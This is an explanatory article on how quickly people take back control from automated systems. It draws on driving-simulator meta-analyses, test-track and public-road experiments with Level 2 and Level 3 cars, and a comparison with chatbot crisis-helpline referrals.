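# How quickly humans take over when automated systems hand back control

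## What must happen before a person is back in control

A handover is the transfer of a task from an automated system to a person. It happens when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, and many systems count as safe only because somebody can step in at that point. Cars that drive themselves on motorways, driverless taxis, chatbots that talk with people in distress, and telephone and online services that sort patients by urgency all depend on handovers. A handover starts with a takeover request, the system's signal for a person to resume control or make a decision. Takeover time runs from that request to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the same request to when human action is needed.

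A driver on a German motorway can legally watch a film while Drive Pilot is active. German regulators approved this Mercedes-Benz system in December 2024 for speeds of up to 95 km/h. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the system can always hand control back to the driver, and its prompts grow more urgent if the driver does not respond. If the driver still does not respond within the allotted time, the car brakes to a controlled standstill with its hazard lights on.

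When a person alone at home tells ChatGPT that they want to die, the chatbot shows them the details of a crisis line. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines, offered through a partnership with the helpline network ThroughLine, that users can reach through one-click messages. Trained listeners staff these lines. A car that hands back control already has a driver in it, but here a listener still has to answer.

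### The steps and their sum

Both handovers begin before any human notices them, when the software detects that it has reached a limit. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, by Wintersberger, Green and Riener, separates scheduled handovers, such as a motorway exit that the system can see coming, from imminent ones, which arise at short notice. Scheduled handovers can be easy to detect, but a chatbot rarely has such a predictable limit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that builds up over time through subtle or evolving cues. If the software misses those cues, it sends no request, so response-time statistics miss the failure.

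After the system sends the request, a person has to be available to receive it. That person notices the signal, stops what they were doing, works out what is going on and acts. Then the action has to take effect. A car, for example, needs some distance to brake. The driver watching the film is available from the start, but stopping the other activity can take longer than it sounds. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that a driver who is eating or playing a game may be unable to take in the road at all until they have put down the food or the device.

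The crisis case has an unusual extra step because the request appears on the screen of the person who needs help. The helpline learns of it only if that person taps the message or dials. The person then waits for an available counsellor, who must find out through conversation how great the danger is.

Put together, the delay is a plain sum:

total delay = recognition + wait for a person + orientation + action

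Before regaining control, a person must go through orientation, which means noticing and understanding the situation, and then action, which includes making an input and waiting for it to take effect. Safety depends on how often the total time for both exceeds the time budget.

The time budget starts only when the request goes out, so slow recognition by the software shortens the budget without changing the driver's measured response time. Suppose a car's sensors could first pick up a closed lane when it is 10 seconds ahead, and the software needs 4 seconds to be sure of it, which leaves the driver 6 seconds. The handover fails if the whole sum exceeds 10 seconds or, equivalently, if the last three terms exceed 6.

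### How large the budget should be

Researchers have not agreed on how many seconds of warning a driver needs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers in cars and found that 7 seconds was a common choice for distracted drivers, though individual studies recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. A car at 95 km/h travels about 185 metres in 7 seconds. At 130 km/h it covers that distance in about 5 seconds, so a warning that always comes at the same distance gives a fast driver less time.

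Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also tend to respond more slowly when the time budget is longer, so designers cannot simply measure takeover time and then set the budget to match. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then get somewhat worse as it becomes needlessly long. This relationship is only proposed, and they call for experiments to quantify it.

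The buffer, the time left after the driver's first input, makes up about 70% of a recommended time budget. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that studies had recommended, and the remainder averaged 6.00 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself.

Researchers generally measure the time until the driver's first input, which they define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal past 10%. Some stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. That earlier moment is a poor guide to safety because getting physically ready is almost a reflex, and according to the review, the time it takes hardly changes from one situation to another.

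Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish "sufficient" from "full" handover. A driver reaches the sufficient stage when they are physically able to steer and control speed. They reach the full stage when they also understand the traffic around them, which an experimenter might infer from glances at the mirrors or from steady steering. A driver who has reached only the sufficient stage can respond very quickly and still steer into a car they have not seen.

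### What the machine does in the meantime

A slow response is less dangerous if the machine can cope until it comes. For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here:

- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout.
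- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request.
- At Level 4 the system does all the driving under certain conditions and can also bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help.

A Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready to take over immediately. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 3 car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. In one of the standard's examples, a car with a failed radar sensor slows down while the driver gets ready. The standard requires the request to come early enough for an appropriate response but gives no exact figure. Manufacturers have to work out how much time is enough, along with regulators, some of whom set time limits.

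If nobody responds, the car should end up in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. A Level 4 car must be able to reach this state by itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder or stopping in its lane. SAE International uses a different term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the emergency stop a vehicle makes when a Level 3 driver never responds, as in the film case. A Level 3 system does not have to be able to find a good place to stop, so it may leave the car in a motorway lane, where other vehicles could hit it.

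Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, and its future is a little unclear. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class for 2026 would come to the United States with a supervised Level 2 system instead, while engineers worked on a faster Level 3 system for later. But SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported that Level 3 would be available on the consumer version by the end of the year. The driverless taxi is the familiar example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

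These levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, and SAE International states explicitly that people might not play it. A Level 3 design assumes that the driver will notice a request to take over, just as people notice a ringing telephone without watching it. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) reports on a study with the inspection company DEKRA in which drivers had to work on a tablet. The researchers concluded that people are only partially able to take over quickly and safely after a technical malfunction.

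Stopping a car on the hard shoulder removes much of the danger, because the danger comes from the car's movement. A chatbot has no equivalent, since ending a conversation with a suicidal person leaves them in the same danger, alone with a phone number. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not at that time refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. Under that arrangement, the referral ended if the user did not make contact.

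### A person for each machine, or a shared pool

A driver watching a film while the car drives itself is a dedicated backup, responsible for only one machine, so the car never has to wait while they deal with another. Nearly all of the delay is the time they need to get oriented. They have to look up, shift their attention from the film to driving, and understand a traffic situation that they did not see develop.

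Crisis lines and the staff who support driverless taxis are both pooled backups, groups of people who serve requests from many callers or machines. Much of the taxi staff's work is remote assistance, in which they advise the vehicle but it still does the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is quick once the worker has the picture on the screen, so almost all of the delay may come from reaching a worker.

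Pooling helpers means a company does not have to pay one person per car, and the helpers are at their desks expecting requests, unlike someone who is halfway through a film. But their number is fixed for the shift, so cars have to wait when requests outnumber free helpers. If ten helpers are free and forty cars send requests at once, thirty cars wait, and a better alert sound or camera view won't change that. A wait of a few minutes is acceptable if the car has stopped at a quiet kerb, but not if it is on a railway crossing.

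Crisis lines could face high demand from chatbot users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that involve suicidal thinking "extremely rare", which is true as a proportion. But NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from OpenAI's own data, that more than a million users discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. Many of these users will never contact a helpline, but a modest change in how often the chatbot shows a helpline number, or in how many people use it, could send a lot of extra contacts to counsellors whom OpenAI does not employ.

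Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which connects a user in crisis with someone they can turn to. This is closer to a dedicated backup, because the user does not have to queue for a stranger. But the contact is not on duty and may be asleep, and according to NPR's report, somebody in crisis may find the feature hard to set up.

### Why a good average can hide failures

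According to Liang and colleagues, takeover times in cars are typically right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority, the tail of the distribution, takes much longer. An average hides this tail. If 100 drivers each have 7 seconds to get the car under control, and 90 need 2 seconds while ten need 9, the mean is 2.7 seconds but ten drivers fail. If all 100 needed exactly 4 seconds, the mean would be higher but they would all take over in time.

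Wintersberger and colleagues criticised studies for often reporting the minimum or mean time, when safety may depend on the maximum or on a percentile, such as the time within which 99 out of 100 drivers have responded.

When cars share a pool of remote operators, slow responses tend to come together, unlike those of individual drivers, because a full queue delays every car in it. A single event such as a power cut can also make many cars send requests within the same few minutes. If a helpline answers in 10 seconds on 29 days of a 30-day month and in 10 minutes on the other day, with the same number of calls each day, its mean wait for the month is just under 30 seconds, even though everyone who called on the slow day waited 10 minutes.

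Long waits for a human can cluster when requests rise well above the level managers staffed for, or during the night shift if staffing falls further than requests do. A service can accurately report an excellent average response time while both problems persist. Anyone evaluating a promise of human backup therefore needs to know whether it holds when many requests come at once and at night.

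## Driving simulator experiments on takeover time

Most of what researchers know about takeover time comes from driving simulators. A typical simulator has a seat, a steering wheel and pedals in front of large screens, and some of the more expensive ones also move. Researchers can present every participant with the same hazard at the same moment without risking a real crash, and record each movement of the wheel and pedals.

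### One takeover, step by step

In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly typical experiment with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. They first explained what the automated car could and could not do, then gave each driver a ten-minute practice drive, and more practice if they wanted it.

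In the experiment, the car drove at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while the participant did a memory task called the n-back. A blue box appeared in a series of positions, and the participant pressed a button whenever it returned to its position from n steps earlier. The 2-back version requires continuously keeping track of the last two positions, while the 0-back version requires no recall.

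At a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into the automated drive, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" in a corner of the windscreen. Two crashed vehicles blocked the lane 7 seconds ahead, or about 194 metres at that speed. The participant had to stop the memory task, press a button to enable manual driving, pull into the left lane, pass the crash, return to the right lane and give control back to the car.

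Every participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three levels of the memory task. The researchers varied the order so that each scenario came equally often at each point in the sequence. Otherwise, the later scenarios would have looked easier because drivers had practised. After each takeover, participants rated how demanding it was and how capable they felt.

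Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether a car could predict a driver's takeover time. They subtracted each driver's rating of the demand from their rating of their own capability and called the result "perceived spare capacity". Average takeover time fell by about a third of a second for each extra point of spare capacity, and a straight line fitted these averages almost perfectly. But spare capacity explained only about 13% of the variation between individual takeovers, with an average error of 0.94 seconds. A model that used 13 driver characteristics, such as age, experience and trust in automation, explained about 1%. The drivers also gave their ratings after the takeover, so a car could not use them to decide when to send the request. A slow takeover may also have led a driver to give a lower rating.

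Two more papers, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* by Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), analyse other aspects of the takeovers but appear to use the same 57 drivers, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

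One laboratory usually tests one road and one kind of hazard. To find effects that hold more widely, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They collected 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The TU Delft papers describe these figures as 520 takeovers, but each one is the mean for a group of drivers, so individual times must have varied more widely. The shortest and longest means also come from very different tasks. Drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took a mean of 0.87 seconds. The mean of nearly 20 seconds comes from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

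Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as driving with and without a handheld device, and averaged the differences. Because everything else in the study stayed the same, this comparison can show what causes a delay. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with mean takeover time across all the studies. This uses far more data, but it can mix up causes. For example, studies in more realistic simulators tended to have older participants, so an apparent effect of age could partly reflect the equipment. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while allowing every study to have its own baseline:

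ln(mean takeover time) = baseline + effects of the conditions + difference between studies + remaining variation

Since the model uses logarithms, each condition multiplies the takeover time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. For a Level 3 car that sounds an alert in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider and a driver looking at a mounted screen, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device instead, the time is 1.26 times as long, or 2.71 seconds. If only the urgency changes and the situation is not urgent, it is 1.59 times as long, or 3.43 seconds. Both changes together give about 4.3 seconds.

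The table shows the main effects Zhang and colleagues found. The middle column comes from comparisons within studies, and the right-hand column shows how the model's 2.15 seconds would change.

| Condition | Average difference within studies | Model estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | 3.43 s if urgency is low |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower | 2.71 s |
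| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower | 1.95 s without the visual task |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Not in the model |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster | 2.66 s without sound |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster | 1.80 s if the car adds vibration to sound |
| Other traffic to consider | 0.49 s slower | 2.58 s |

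The figures for traffic, and those comparing sound or vibration with a visual alert, each come from five or fewer studies. But it is plausible that a purely visual alert works badly, because a driver looking at a tablet can miss it. Refining an alert that already makes a sound or vibrates seems to save little time. Adding information about where the hazard was had almost no effect on takeover time, though it might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

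Handheld devices cause a delay that a better alert cannot remove, because drivers have to free their hands and move them back to the wheel. Zhang's team had earlier found that this movement takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Tasks that involved only listening or mental effort had no significant effect in the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent request is possible and showing films or email on a mounted display instead.

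Age made no consistent difference to takeover time in the six studies that compared age groups directly. In five of them, the older group had an average age of 60 or more. Older people generally have slower reactions, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may compensate by driving more cautiously and taking over promptly even when they do not have to. Six studies are not many, and results vary between experiments. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review of time budgets, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones, while another found no significant difference.

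Researchers also disagree about some of the other effects. NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, summarises Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies. Sekadakis and Yannis agree that alerts shorten takeover time, and they estimate that each extra second of time budget lengthens it by 1.8%. However, they associate urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both.

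Differences in definition may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues counted a situation as urgent if a collision was no more than 8 seconds away or if the researchers had told drivers to respond as fast as possible. For traffic, they considered whether the driver had to take other road users into account, not how busy the road was. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review supports Zhang and colleagues' result on traffic. Young drivers without a phone took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one.

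### Slower conditions also have a longer tail

In conditions where drivers take longer on average to take over, their times also vary more. Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for 397 conditions. The correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

One would expect this if delays grow in proportion to a driver's takeover time. Suppose holding a phone makes everyone take 26% longer. A driver who would otherwise take 2 seconds loses about half a second, but one who would take 10 seconds loses 2.6. If a manufacturer adds the average delay to the time budget, fast drivers get more extra time than they need and slow drivers get too little.

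An illustrative calculation shows how large the tail can be. Assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Such a distribution has no negative times and a long tail of slow ones. Let the mean be 5 seconds and the standard deviation 4 seconds. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and μ is their mean, then:

σ² = ln(1 + 4²/5²) ≈ 0.495, so σ ≈ 0.703

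μ = ln(5) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.362

About 9% of drivers take longer than the 10-second limit. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.362)/0.703 ≈ 1.34 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms, and about 9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Half of drivers respond within 3.9 seconds, and one in a hundred needs more than 20. If the mean and standard deviation of the times in seconds were both halved, only about 1% of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds.

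Takeover times in this invented example vary more than those in many experiments. The mean is 28% higher than the median, the time within which half of the drivers respond. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher. With that smaller gap and the same mean of 5 seconds, about 5% of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds, compared with 9% in the example.

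Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the mean takeover times they collected better than a normal one. A curve fitted to means does not show how the slowest individuals behave, and it should not be extended to very rare events. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate crash risk or recommend a safe time budget from their data. A crash might happen because the driver is asleep, and an experiment with alert volunteers provides very little evidence of how often that happens.

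### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as when a car is approaching a planned motorway exit. Their 26 participants responded more slowly and less consistently when reading a newspaper than when monitoring the system. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph and takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

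A driver who took 25.7 seconds to take over would have been too slow for almost any time budget that researchers commonly test. It is unclear whether that driver needed so long or saw no reason to hurry.

Other experiments suggest that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. According to Zhang and colleagues, Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies found that mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 seconds and 3.04 with 7 seconds. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in a review by Liang and colleagues, takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, but fell to 3.08 with 15 seconds.

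Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using braking research by the psychologist Heikki Summala, who distinguished how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they want to. A driver with time to spare can check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before touching the wheel. At TU Delft, Liang and colleagues found that drivers with longer takeover times looked at the side mirrors more. But these drivers also tended to feel less capable and find the task harder, so not all of them were taking longer simply because they chose to be careful.

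Part of the pattern may also be an artefact. If the car crashes after 3 seconds, a takeover time of 5 seconds cannot be recorded. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means left out drivers who never responded, which makes those means too low. This bias should be largest for short time budgets, which give slow drivers the least time to respond.

Much of the difference between urgent and relaxed takeovers is probably due to drivers choosing to take their time. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low, and people probably don't physically need longer when there is no danger. The delay from a handheld device seems to have much more to do with being unable to respond sooner. For newspaper readers, the delay is a mix of both, since putting down a newspaper takes time but a reader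 may also want to finish the sentence. Eriksson and Stanton did not test an urgent scenario, so their experiment cannot show how quickly their slowest driver could have taken over.

For a planned exit, this uncertainty matters less because the car can request a takeover earlier. Eriksson warned in the University of Southampton's summary that a lead time of 7 seconds, which some studies of emergencies had used, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that designers should not necessarily aim for a low mean takeover time, and would prefer sensors that detect problems from farther away so that drivers have enough time.

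### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel after one second and then braking violently. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, including how hard drivers brake and steer, how well they keep to their lane, whether they crash and how long they need to bring the car under control. Another common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time that remained before the car would have hit something if it had kept the same speed and direction.

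Nobody crashed in the TU Delft experiment, but Liang and colleagues reported that denser traffic made takeovers much rougher, with drivers braking harder, steering more sharply and coming closer to a collision. A harder memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision but did not significantly change their braking or steering.

Liang and colleagues then examined the buffer, meaning the time left after the driver's first input. Drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left performed best and were the most satisfied, and the researchers conclude that this is a good length for the buffer. The experiment does not really support that conclusion, because every driver had the same 7 seconds, and those with 6 seconds left were the ones who had responded within about a second. The result shows only that fast responders drove more smoothly. Slow responders might plausibly have driven more smoothly with a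 longer budget, but researchers would have to vary the budget to find out.

Sekadakis and Yannis found the opposite relationship across the studies they combined. Shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crash rates. The two findings are compatible because, across different experiments, many of the shortest times come from emergencies, which also force drivers to brake and swerve. In Delft, everyone faced a crash at the same distance, so a short time was more likely to mean that the driver was ready. A takeover time of 1.5 seconds is therefore not enough to tell whether a driver was attentive or frightened.

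Drivers are still regaining control after their first input. Liang and colleagues measured the time from that input until drivers had finished braking or changed lanes. Drivers who took longer braked and steered more sharply and felt less safe. Those who finished in under a second also performed poorly, probably because they rushed. Neither traffic nor the memory task significantly affected this time, but the manoeuvre was the same in each trial, and a more complicated one might have taken longer.

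Any single measure of takeover quality can be misleading. For example, drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision, which suggests a safe takeover, by braking abruptly (Radlmayr and colleagues, cited in the review by Liang and colleagues). Abrupt braking is uncomfortable for the people in the car, and the driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

The participants generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that a driver's preferred budget was roughly 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so someone who took 3 seconds would want about 8.7 seconds. Because nobody had crashed, the researchers interpret this as a wish for less stress. They suggest that a car add a buffer to its predicted takeover time, of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. This rule came closer to the drivers' preferences than a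 fixed 7 seconds, reducing the average error by 13%. However, no participant drove with such a variable budget, and the rule depends on predicting individual takeover times, which was difficult in the same experiment.

### How far the laboratory results apply

Simulator participants know that a request is coming. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of summer school slides by Martens and Zhang (2020), lists this among the limitations of the 2019 meta-analysis, which they helped to write. The TU Delft drivers had just practised taking over and never waited more than a minute for the next request. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received requests after 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who has been watching a film for an hour on the motorway is likely to be much less prepared.

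The meta-analysis estimated that drivers took over roughly half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, and about a second faster the second time they took over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the published means include practised takeovers. On a real road, drivers may have to take over for the first time in months.

Data cleaning can also remove the failures that safety engineers would most want to see. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of their 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that enabled manual driving. Excluding them was reasonable in a study that aimed to predict takeover time, since their measured times would have been wrong. But in a real car, a driver who forgets the button may steer without effect as the car approaches the obstacle.

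The absence of danger could bias the results in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they do not feel at risk, which would make the measured times too long. Simulator data alone cannot show whether this outweighs the advantage of being alert and prepared. The realism of the simulator had no significant effect on mean takeover times, but even the most realistic simulator does not put drivers in physical danger. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld device, is probably more reliable than the exact number of seconds.

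Many studies publish only a mean and a standard deviation, which is perhaps their most fixable weakness. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to release the time of every takeover, along with measures of quality, so that others can study the tail of the distribution directly. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so they also had little evidence from outside the laboratory to compare with their results.

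## Takeovers on test tracks and public roads

Researchers have also measured takeovers in real cars, where drivers feel the braking and a mistake can do damage. Few people own a car that can drive itself and hand back control, so most of these experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes that software is in control.

Linda Pipkorn of Chalmers University of Technology ran several such experiments with colleagues at Volvo Cars. Their test car had a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the middle of the back seat. When the supposed automation reached its limit, the car played a tone and displayed "Autopilot ending". The driver then had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to take control, while a shrinking red bar counted down 6 seconds.

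### Takeover requests on a test track

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) tested 48 drivers on a rural track near Gothenburg. Each followed a robot-controlled car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds ahead.

The hidden driver had been in control for 33 of the drivers, who had been free to read or use a phone. Seventeen of them received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and 16 received one 18 seconds before. The other 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which manages only the car's speed, and got no request.

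Nobody hit the balloon car. Drivers with the 9-second time budget took 4.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation, and those with 18 seconds took 5.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drivers in both groups looked at the display after about 0.8 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7.

These times are longer than the 2.72-second average in the mostly simulator-based meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. The difference doesn't show that real cars slow people down, because drivers here had to find and hold two buttons, while in most simulator studies they switch off the automation just by braking or steering.

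The two groups took similar times, although simulator drivers tend to take longer when they have more time available. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that their drivers were responding to the request itself, while simulator drivers often respond to a hazard they can see getting closer. The red bar probably mattered too, because both groups saw the same 6-second countdown and drivers with the longer budget couldn't tell that they had more time.

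Three drivers were much slower than the rest. Two pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them, and the third had a phone and a notebook and was sitting with both feet up on the seat. All three happened to be in the group with 18 seconds. Pipkorn's (2022) doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, which brings the experiments together, gives 11.6 seconds as the slowest time to switch off the automation. A driver that slow would have run out of time with the 9-second budget, so luck may partly explain why there were no crashes.

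The thesis also gives lower averages than the paper, between 2.9 and 4.1 seconds across three experiments, perhaps because one set is means and the other medians.

It is less clear that the earlier request made drivers safer. According to the abstract, drivers with the early request braked sooner. But in the results section, nine of the ten late-request drivers who braked did so before the leading car moved aside, compared with two of the seven early-request drivers. The two groups are presumably swapped in one of these passages. Drivers with the early request did steer more gently around the balloon car.

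An easier test produced similar results. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 drivers play a game on a tablet and then take over shortly before a simulated road-work zone made of cones. Nobody crashed, and drivers started steering at about the same time as in manual driving, or earlier, though they drove slightly faster and less smoothly. After 14 minutes of automation, four drivers failed to switch it off at the first attempt. Nobody failed after 4.5 minutes of automation, so some drivers may have forgotten the procedure.

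Simulator studies have found much worse driving after a takeover. In one by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 5 or 7 seconds to respond braked or swerved two to three times as hard as manual drivers. The timing of the request was also different, so the simulator itself may not be the reason. Simulator studies usually send the request when the hazard appears, so a driver has to put down the phone, grab the wheel and avoid the hazard within the same few seconds. On the track, the request came at least 5 seconds before the hazard appeared, and most drivers were ready by the time it did. The cars on the track were also slower than the 120 km/h typical of simulator studies.

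Pipkorn recommends running the same test in a simulator and on a track to separate these explanations. For now, the track results are good evidence that an early request helps, but rather weak evidence that simulators exaggerate the danger.

### Taking over in real traffic

Researchers cannot put a balloon car on a busy road, so public-road experiments test whether drivers can take over when nothing is wrong. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) had thirty drivers take a test car around a ring road in Gothenburg. Each driver received four take-over requests, after four to six minutes of automated driving, and everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

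UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems in the countries that apply it, requires a car to allow at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025).

Although all 30 participants succeeded, a sample this small could miss slower drivers. If one driver in twenty always needed more than 10 seconds, a random sample of 30 would include no such driver about 21% of the time (0.95 to the power of 30). The participants were also not a random sample. They all worked for Volvo Cars, although not on automated driving, and they had practised taking over beforehand.

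Practice seems to speed up takeovers on real roads, as it does in simulators. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström and colleagues tested 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that they took over faster as they gained experience. Pipkorn thinks the Bay Area drivers took considerably longer than the drivers in Gothenburg because they had no training.

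Drivers may also take over somewhat faster on the road than in a simulator when they have had similar preparation. An on-road experiment by Eriksson and colleagues found this, as cited in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues. This fits the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that people hurry less when they are in no danger.

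Drivers can switch off the automation without knowing what is happening outside. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) examined video of the Gothenburg drivers frame by frame to see where they were looking. At the moment of the take-over request, 37% of gazes were on the road. One second later, 8% were, because the request had made drivers look down at the display behind the steering wheel. They took about 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they did in ordinary driving.

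About 5% of drivers took control without having looked at the road ahead. In Wintersberger and colleagues' terms, they had reached a sufficient handover but were far from a full one. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting the message onto the windscreen, but warn that drivers could then stare at the message instead of the traffic beyond it.

### When the car sends no request

In another of Pipkorn's track experiments, 76 participants spent 30 minutes supervising a car that behaved like a nearly perfect Level 2 system. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a balloon car or a garbage bag. The test car did not respond and issued no takeover request, and 28% of the drivers crashed.

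The drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road, and nearly all the participants looked surprised when they saw the obstacle. Some of those who crashed steered too late, and others never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust in the system, and in interviews they said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

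All 33 drivers who received a takeover request before the balloon car appeared avoided crashing, and the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. The request told drivers that it was their job to act and also gave them several seconds to prepare, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) compiled ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 clips of everyday driving from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment when a driver-assistance system switched off. In most clips the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. Wang and Zhou excluded these and kept 6,206 hand-checked events in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

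The drivers began to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. The median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so the 65.6% partly reflects how each car's software works, not just how alert the drivers were.

The dataset gives no takeover time comparable with the simulator figures, because these were Level 2 systems and the drivers mostly took over without being asked. Without a request, there is no starting point from which to measure. A driver who had worried about the car ahead for five seconds would look the same in the data as one who had noticed it half a second before taking over.

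ADAS-TO is more informative about what happens after control changes hands. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time-to-collision, as many simulator researchers do. For one car following another, the formula is:

time-to-collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car doing 108 km/h that is 40 metres behind one doing 90 km/h is closing at 5 metres per second, so its time-to-collision is 8 seconds. If the cars are not getting closer, the measure does not apply.

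In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before, so the situation usually got more dangerous after the driver had taken over.

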